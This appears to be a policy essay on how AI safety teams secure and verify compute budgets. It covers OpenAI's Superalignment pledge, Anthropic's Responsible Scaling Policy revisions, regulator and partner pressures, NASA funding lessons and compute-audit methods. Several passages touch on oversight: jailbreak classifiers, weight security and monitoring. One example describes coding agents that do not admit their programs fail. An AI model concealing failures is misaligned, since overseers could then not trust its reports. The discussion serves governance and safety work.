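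On 29 September, the White House offered a voluntary accord on what it calls "super intelligence". Brockman signed for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, along with the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

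Even so, the accord is useful inside the companies that signed it. It commits them to internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also stresses controls, audits and board oversight. A safety lead at Meta or Google can ask who is on the internal team and what its budget is. The accord doesn't set a budget, and a company could assign the work to only two people. But refusing to fund the team would be awkward for a chief executive who promised the president he would empower it.

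Congress could also preempt the state laws by barring states from regulating AI safety. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress preempted SB 53 instead, a team whose posts depended on that law could lose its best argument for them, so the team should get those posts into the company's ordinary budget while SB 53 is in force.

### When a partner wants less caution

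Commercial partners can also set conditions, and unlike regulators, they can often act without waiting for a law. Microsoft was an early case. It supplied OpenAI's compute, owned a stake in the company and had the right to use its models. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In late 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some Bing users in India without the board's review.

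Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. This inaction was OpenAI's concession, though it's unclear whether anyone negotiated it.

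Microsoft got its test early and seems to have faced no penalty for going around the board. This is the waiver problem from the release bargain, with the partner granting itself the waiver. The episode also damaged trust within OpenAI. Later accounts of Altman's dismissal describe directors who were troubled that they had learned of the India tests from an employee and not from him. A joint board needs some way to penalize a breach, such as a contract that suspends the partner's access to the next model until the board has reviewed the last one.

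### A supplier that can take chips back

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the compute at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival AI developer. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *Anthropic's compute week* in the newsletter sensemaker. The newsletter also reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that SpaceX can take the chips back if Anthropic's AI does something harmful to humanity. The newsletter relies on Musk's post and doesn't quote the contract, so the exact condition, any notice period and any right of appeal remain unclear.

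If the contract contains such a term, Anthropic gave a competitor some power over its research in return for chips it could use within a month. There appear to be no public reports so far of any resulting harm or of SpaceX using the right. But the potential harm is large. A cluster of 220,000 GPUs supplies 5.28 million GPU-hours a day, enough to meet the research division's whole request for 142,800 GPU-hours in 39 minutes.

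A safety team could try to use the term in a budget request. If there were a 1% chance each year of losing the cluster for 30 days, the expected loss would be about 1.6 million GPU-hours a year. Monitoring that used 60,000 GPU-hours a quarter, or 240,000 a year, would save as much compute as it used if it reduced that chance by about 15%. This argument works only if good behaviour protects the contract. Musk seems to be the sole judge of what harms humanity, and he also owns a company that would gain if Anthropic ran short of chips. Better monitoring gives Anthropic evidence for a dispute, but it can't remove his interest in the outcome. To protect its research, Anthropic would do better to negotiate a precise definition of harm, time to fix the problem and a neutral person to decide.

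Suppliers also have political interests. Before the accord, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI joined after a short delay, while Anthropic didn't sign. Restricting open models would presumably reduce the number of companies that need chips, so a supplier can support better security at its customers and still oppose the legislation those customers' safety teams want.

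### The Pentagon and limits on use

The US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Early the next year, the two sides disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was willing to support most military work but asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

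Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the customer. The $200 million contract was small, at little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation put much more revenue at risk because it also affected defence contractors' use of Claude. Rao warned in a court filing that the government's actions could cut the company's revenue for the year by billions of dollars. Revenue still grew very quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

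In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

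A developer may need to change a model after delivery to fix a dangerous flaw or add a safeguard, but a military customer may see that access as a way for a contractor to interfere in an operation. Such a customer will gladly pay for protected weights and isolated systems, which help security teams, but may resist monitoring that reports back to the developer. A company can reduce this conflict by agreeing in the contract who may change the model, who must approve each change and how quickly safety fixes must be installed.

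The dispute also shows that when one supplier sets limits that the law doesn't, the customer can turn to another. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said its terms included similar limits, but critics questioned how firm they were. If Congress had banned the two uses for every supplier, the Pentagon could not have avoided the limits by choosing another company, and Anthropic's safety staff would not have had to defend them at the company's expense.

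### Who supports which spending

The table lists what a safety or security team can reasonably ask each outside party to support. The entries for suppliers and commercial partners are partly inferred from their interests.

| Outside party | Spending it supports | Limits of that support |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Risk assessment, model tests, security, and staff and compute for those responsible | "Appropriate" resources, with no amount |
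| California, under SB 53 | Risk assessment, weight security, incident reporting | Low fines; depends on the company's own framework |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Checks and safeguards before OpenAI releases a model | Only OpenAI; weak between releases |
| White House, under the accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits | Voluntary; the president opposes a slowdown |
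| Chip and cloud suppliers | Security, and monitoring that protects the contract | Little interest in alignment research; may oppose regulation |
| Commercial partners such as Microsoft | Safeguards that make their products reliable | May resist checks that delay a launch |
| Pentagon | Protected weights and isolated systems | Opposes limits on use and the developer's control after delivery |

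## Wording a commitment so that it holds

No regulator, supplier or government customer has set an amount of compute for safety work, so a safety team that wants guaranteed GPU-hours has to get the promise from its own employer. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023. Within a year it had disbanded the team at the centre of the announcement, and people still disagree about what the company had promised.

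### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. At the start of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its chief research bet, but expected many teams to contribute.

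The promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Leike told the reporters that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The promise therefore helped OpenAI keep researchers before it had delivered the compute, and after that the company had little to gain by delivering it.

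The team, which had about 25 members when it ended, published some research, including experiments in using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But it couldn't get the compute for its more ambitious ideas. Kahn reported that executives turned down its requests for extra GPUs between budget rounds, even though its total allocation never came close to 20%. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

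By then the team had also lost its sponsor, Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse from then on. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Saunders (2024), a former member, told US senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

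Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. These people had reason to feel let down, but their accounts agree with one another and with what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own figure.

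### Who was the compute for?

In the 2024 *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could leave it out. Altman repeated the wider version in public, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

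OpenAI is right that it didn't reserve the compute for the new team alone. The longer sentence in its announcement reserved it for work on superintelligence alignment, which other teams could also do. But OpenAI read the commitment too broadly when it later counted all safety work, because it had described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

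The wording could make a very large difference. Suppose a company gives its superintelligence team 2% of its compute, other research on the same subject 1%, and product safety 17%. That fulfills a promise of 20% for "safety", but the subject the company named gets only 3%, and the team gets a tenth of what its members expected. Even the word "safety" may not strictly limit how the compute is used. Tech Brew reports that Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

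### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the last year.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. The table shows how many units the promise would provide each year under each reading, with the share of that year's compute in brackets.

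| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |

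The most generous reading provides 40 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI's wording rules out the generous reading, because "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute the company had in July 2023. Many readers missed the words "to date". The South China Morning Post left them out and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years".

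The other readings all fit the text. "Compute" can mean a set of chips or an amount of computing. A fifth of OpenAI's chips for four years would have given the team 20 units a year, while a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years would have given it five a year. "Secured" is also vague, since it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger.

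The team reportedly got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, which is too little for a steady 20 units a year, or even five. Even if OpenAI's compute had doubled during the team's ten months, 2% of the new total would have been only 4% of the old one. But if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year, it was on schedule when it disbanded the team. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody could have proved in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the literal promise.

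OpenAI may even have kept the commitment since. Chen said in September 2026 that the company had moved 5–10% of its computing resources toward safety. In the example, 5% of the fourth year's compute is 135 units, more than the 80 that a fifth of the original chips would have given the team. Much of that 5–10% probably goes to monitoring, and whether monitoring counts as superintelligence alignment is debatable. Still, OpenAI could truthfully claim to have used more compute than it promised, though on work that began two years after it refused the Superalignment team's requests.

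The pledge also didn't specify the kind of chip. Suppose a company has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and each new chip does three times as much work an hour as an old one. A safety team given all the old chips would have 20% of the GPU-hours but less than 8% of the computing. Older chips often have less memory too, which makes experiments on the largest models slower or impossible.

### A promise tied to a danger

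Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

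The policy gave no figure for the resources the safeguards would need, apart from the loose estimate of security staffing in the 2024 version. This could help a safety team building a required safeguard, which could ask for whatever it needed to finish because the alternative was to stop work on the next model.

The best first-hand account of how this worked inside the company is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its own policy, and led the 2026 rewrite. He is also Amodei's brother-in-law. Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritized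 the necessary classifiers largely because of the policy.

Building and running the classifiers took work from several departments. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that cloud partners ran the same filters. These people had different managers and plenty of other work. A grant of GPU-hours wouldn't have secured their help, but the Responsible Scaling Officer could go from department to department and get it because everyone knew that the company had publicly set itself this goal.

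Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed they were good enough. Karnofsky says staff who later wanted to loosen a safeguard were often told they would have to explain the change in the next update. He is less sure that resisting jailbreaks on a few subjects deserved all the effort it received.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But much of the effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that stealing the weights would take longer. He worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

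Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history, but it could greatly change a security team's budget.

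ASL-4, the next level, was harder still. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff lost the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. They could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

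The penalty also gave the people doing the measuring a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed the line, because the company would have to pause or slow down if they declared that it had. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt this pressure. A safety team that negotiates a release gate should expect the same problem. A severe penalty makes people work harder on a target they can reach, but if they can't reach it, they may start to argue about whether the target applies.

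### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pause. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but turned many of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to report regularly on the risks from its models and to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals.

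Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would produce clear evidence and persuade governments to act. But its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, while slower laboratory studies didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Above all, Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

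A commentator in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* objected that when Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to some practices alone, it meant that it would not. One reader who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The reader argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another reader said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

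The original text included an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception therefore covered ordinary competition well before Anthropic removed the promise itself.

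Anthropic had also dropped smaller promises. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had removed this commitment without noting the change in its main version history, though it did discuss the change in a marked-up copy on the same page. In 2024, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months. It said this would avoid rushed tests, which is reasonable, but it also meant that Anthropic faced no consequence for missing the deadline.

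*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects the changes to money because each one came at a higher valuation for Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version and $380 billion when it published the third. This doesn't prove investors caused the changes, since the models were also becoming more capable. But a pause would have cost the company more as it grew, and safety teams face the same commitment problem with any promise about the future.

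Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they suggested it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its roadmap. This is a good suggestion, because Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause applies much less to a modest safety budget. A company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its place at the frontier, but it can keep 50 engineers on security whatever they do.

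The roadmap goals are weaker than a budget in this respect. One of the first was to launch ambitious research projects on security, but a company can launch a project with two people. Anthropic reported by 2 April that it had launched the projects, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a stronger promise to "resource and complete" such projects, but doesn't specify the resources.

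Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic chose to delay its next big training run by at least six weeks. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but it then sets the terms itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, much less than the 60 to 90 days that its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended. A safety team can use the extra time when a company chooses to slow down, but it can't plan hiring or tests around a delay that the company hasn't promised.

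### Funding from outside the programme

OpenAI and Anthropic both left control of safety resources with the people whose work the safety teams might delay. Twenty years earlier, investigators of a space shuttle accident had recommended a way to avoid this.

The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own. Cost and schedule pressure could therefore affect their judgement without anyone intending it.

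After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the programmes kept paying for much of the safety work at its field centres, so staff who were independent on the organisation chart still depended on the programmes for money.

In August 2003, the Columbia board recommended a separate engineering authority that would set technical standards, independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body allowed to waive a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

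NASA adopted much of this. In 2003 it set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and analyses, with money from outside the programmes. It also created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, but within a few years delegated much of that authority to engineering and safety staff at the field centres. Its later rules kept the principle that people with this authority are funded independently of the programmes they check.

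In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery flew safely that July. Because their funding was separate, they could object without risking their own budgets, but Griffin still made the final decision.

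NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22, but that is only weak evidence that the changes worked. At the earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was (111/113)<sup>22</sup>, or about 68%.

An AI company could copy the funding rule by putting its finance chief or a board committee, instead of its research chief, in charge of the budget for tests and monitoring. In the earlier example of a late data centre, safety was cut along with other research and fell from 20 units of compute to 10. If someone other than the research chief had controlled those units, safety would have kept all 20, and other projects would have fallen from 180 units to 80, a loss of 56% instead of 50%. A safety team with separate funding should therefore expect some resentment from other researchers.

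The NASA model suits testing better than it suits alignment research. Testers benefit from having no stake in the schedule, but researchers whose methods have to go into the next training run need to work closely with the people doing the training. A company can fund the two groups separately and make only the testers independent of the training team.

A company can also give up control of the money by paying it into an independent fund. According to The New Yorker, Altman had talked about endowing a prize before he settled on an in-house team in 2023. If OpenAI had paid money into such a fund, its executives couldn't have taken it back when chips became scarce. But outside researchers would probably have had less access to OpenAI's unreleased models, and they would still have needed to find compute.

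### A drafting checklist

It's best to settle the details before the company announces anything, because the company gets credit for the announcement. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups that gave them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that this is less than Altman had pledged, though still worth having.

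The research division with a million GPU-hours a quarter can use the following list to protect the 82,800 hours it needs for tests, experiments and reruns.

- Total. Promise a share and a minimum number of hours, whichever is more. The share lets safety's hours grow with the division. If the division shrinks to 700,000 hours, a share of 8.3% would give the team only about 58,000, but the minimum keeps it at 82,800. The promise should also list the work that counts, and say who decides about mixed projects.
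- Period. Fix an amount for each quarter, with start and end dates. A single total for four years lets the company leave nearly all of it until the end.
- Chip quality. Give the safety team the same mix of chips as the capability teams, or convert the hours. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, three hours on it should count as one.
- Owner. Name a post whose holder can use the hours without asking again, and who takes over if that post is empty. Superalignment's budget depended too much on one person's standing with his colleagues.
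- Exceptions. List the events that allow the company to withhold hours, who can invoke them and for how long. When METR proposed policies like Anthropic's in 2023, it wanted any company that used such an exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so. Changes to the promise itself should take effect only after two quarters' notice, or the company can avoid every other term by rewriting it.
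- Reporting. Set a date for publishing hours granted and hours used, at least inside the company. People who left OpenAI in 2024 risked losing their shares if they criticised it, so those who knew most about the missing compute had a financial reason to keep quiet. The promise should protect anyone who reports a shortfall. In its agreement with OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research kept the right to disclose when the company declines to confirm a finding, and a safety team could ask for something similar.
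- Consequence of breach. Say what happens automatically if the hours don't arrive. The penalty should cost the company more than it saves by waiting, but not so much that people hide the shortfall to avoid it.

When a company's compute is growing quickly, it has to return more hours than it withheld to give the safety team the share it promised. If its total compute triples in a year, it grows by a factor of 3<sup>1/4</sup> each quarter, or about 32%. A company that withholds 10,000 hours would therefore have to return about 13,200 a quarter later to give up the same share.

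For the research division, the whole promise might read:

> From 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2029, the head of safety, or a deputy if the post is empty, will control 8.3% of the GPU-hours the research division uses each quarter, and never fewer than 82,800. The hours will be on the same mix of chips that other teams use. They are for testing new models and for alignment experiments, and the head of safety will decide which projects qualify. Monitoring has a separate budget. Only the chief executive may withhold hours, and only if a data centre fails or opens late. The chief executive must first give the board written reasons, and may withhold hours for only one quarter at a time. The division will report hours granted and used to the board and all research staff within 30 days of each quarter's end, and will not penalise anyone who reports a shortfall. It will make up any missing hours in the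 next quarter, plus a third more, and will start no new frontier training run until it has done so. Changes to these terms take effect after two quarters' notice.

The research chief will probably object most to the ban on new training runs. If the safety team has to compromise, it could let a run start while the company still owes hours, as long as the first chips to become free are used to make up those hours.

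## Checking that the resources arrive

Under the promise drafted for the research division, the company has until 30 July to report on the GPU-hours it owed the safety team from April to June. A team that waits for the report could lose a whole quarter before it can show that anything is wrong.

It's better to check every week, using the same job logs that supplied the baseline. The team is due 82,800 GPU-hours over 13 weeks, or about 6,400 a week. If it has received only 24,000 after six weeks, instead of about 38,200, it would need 8,400 a week for the rest of the quarter to catch up. That is almost a third more than planned, and its researchers may not be able to prepare experiments that fast. The research chief can still move chips if the team complains in week six, but by week 12 the only remedy is to give it compute from the next quarter.

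The team should compare the chip hours it was promised with the hours available to it, not just the hours it used, because a team can also leave chips unused when it has too few engineers.

The computing hours a team receives can also be hard to use. The programs that assign jobs to chips often let important jobs interrupt less important ones. An experiment that has to restart four times uses many more hours than one that runs straight through, and the log records them all as delivered. The team should therefore check whether its jobs wait or stop more often than capability researchers' jobs.

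Outsiders can't see these logs. They need published figures, or someone they trust who has access.

### Larsen and Dean's method

Larsen and Dean published a detailed plan for such figures on 17 November 2026. They mainly want to let outsiders confirm that a company has slowed its capability research, but the same records would help show whether safety work got its compute.

The company starts by logging every workload, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time it ran and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs it started. For a monitoring job, the log links to the workloads it monitors. An auditor could use those links to check whether monitoring covers everything the company promised to monitor.

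Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, so it can't present many hours on poor chips as a large amount of compute. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare or broken machines and new racks that aren't running yet. It separates any customer traffic that it later uses for training, because that traffic improves its models too.

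The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, chip conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of the projects it has classified as non-capability work. Larsen and Dean suggest about 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category is mislabelled, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% for one report and 97% over six reports. Readers still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

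Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, first in the framework required by California's SB 53 and later in financial filings. They expect this to make the figures more accurate even before the audit, because a chief executive who could be liable for a mistake will want staff to check them.

A disclosure can be wrong because some compute was never logged, because staff put work in the wrong category, or because executives lied to the auditor or employees lied to executives. For these reasons, Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure is an estimate rather than a trial result.

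An error of 6% might be acceptable for verifying a slowdown but not a safety budget, if it means six percentage points of all compute. In one pair of examples, capability research falls from 66% of all compute to 20%, a change much larger than the error. But non-capability research gets only 4% in the sample disclosure, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the 6% is instead a proportion of each category, the true figure is between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which is precise enough. A safety team that wants to rely on such an audit should ask for a separate error estimate for its own line.

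Companies may also refuse to let an auditor read logs full of trade secrets and customer data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an alternative in which devices on the company's network record evidence of what ran on its chips. The company keeps the evidence but gives the auditor a signed hash of each record, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the record. Later, the auditor picks some records at random, and the company feeds them into a secure system that releases only the facts both sides agreed to disclose.

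*Verification of frontier AI* (2025), written by United Nations advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Allocation here means the split between broad uses such as training and inference. It's much harder to verify how much of a company's research is for safety, because two people can read the same code and disagree about its purpose.

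### Work that serves both safety and capability

Suppose the research division uses a million GPU-hours in a quarter, including 60,000 on tests and experiments that are purely for safety. Another 40,000 go to a project that trains coding agents to admit when their programs don't work. This makes the agents less deceptive, and customers will like it too.

The safety share is 10% if the project counts as safety work and 6% if it counts as capability work. The company promised 8.3%, so it kept its promise only if the project counts as safety work. The table compares five possible classification rules.

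| Rule for the 40,000-hour project | Safety hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Any capability benefit makes it capability work | 60,000 | 6% |
| Its main purpose decides, and that is safety | 100,000 | 10% |
| Divide it by purpose, with 60% for safety | 84,000 | 8.4% |
| Deduct an estimated capability benefit of one-fifth | 92,000 | 9.2% |
| Count it as safety if the company publishes the code and results | 100,000 | 10% |

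Larsen and Dean's rule, the first, is the hardest to abuse, because a company can't turn a capability project into a safety project by finding some safety benefit in it. However, it may discourage useful work, since the honesty project doesn't count toward the 8.3% a safety lead has to reach. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns against this kind of side effect. One aim of its seven principles for measuring a model's cost and compute is to avoid discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk.

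Classifying a project by its main purpose is simple, but it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate that purpose. Dividing the hours seems fairer but depends on a number nobody can check. If the reviewer counts 55% of the project as safety work instead of 60%, the total falls to 82,000 hours and the company has broken its promise.

The last two rules are based on the AI Futures Project's suggestions for a legal minimum. The group proposed making companies publish the work. It also suggested that auditors could confirm that the compute goes to safety research, estimate what the company would gain by using the findings in its best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. The one-fifth in the table comes from the group's modelling, which assumed that giving safety 25% of compute would improve capabilities as much as giving capability research another 5%. An advantage of estimating the benefit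 is that the estimate depends on what the work does, not on what its managers intended. But auditors can't estimate the benefit well until the results are in, so this rule suits a yearly audit better than a quarterly budget.

For a promise inside a company, the strict rule is probably best, with a separate budget for mixed projects. The honesty project could then go ahead without using up the safety team's hours or counting toward management's target. The two sides should classify each large project before it starts, because by the end of the quarter each side will know which classification favors it.

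Public figures based on strict classification also don't measure safety spending directly. Larsen and Dean's non-capability category can include research unrelated to safety, while safety work that also improves models goes into the capability category. Their 4% could therefore be higher or lower than the share a company spends on safety.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company may be willing to let outsiders see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

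METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much Anthropic spent running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, according to long extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped with the analysis. Their help probably made the work better informed, but it also made METR more dependent on the company it was reviewing.

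METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, Infobae reports.

Access changed the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, but METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic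 that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the company's February report. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The public can check much less of this than METR could. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to describe its access and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. thezvi suggests Congress should ask for the full version.

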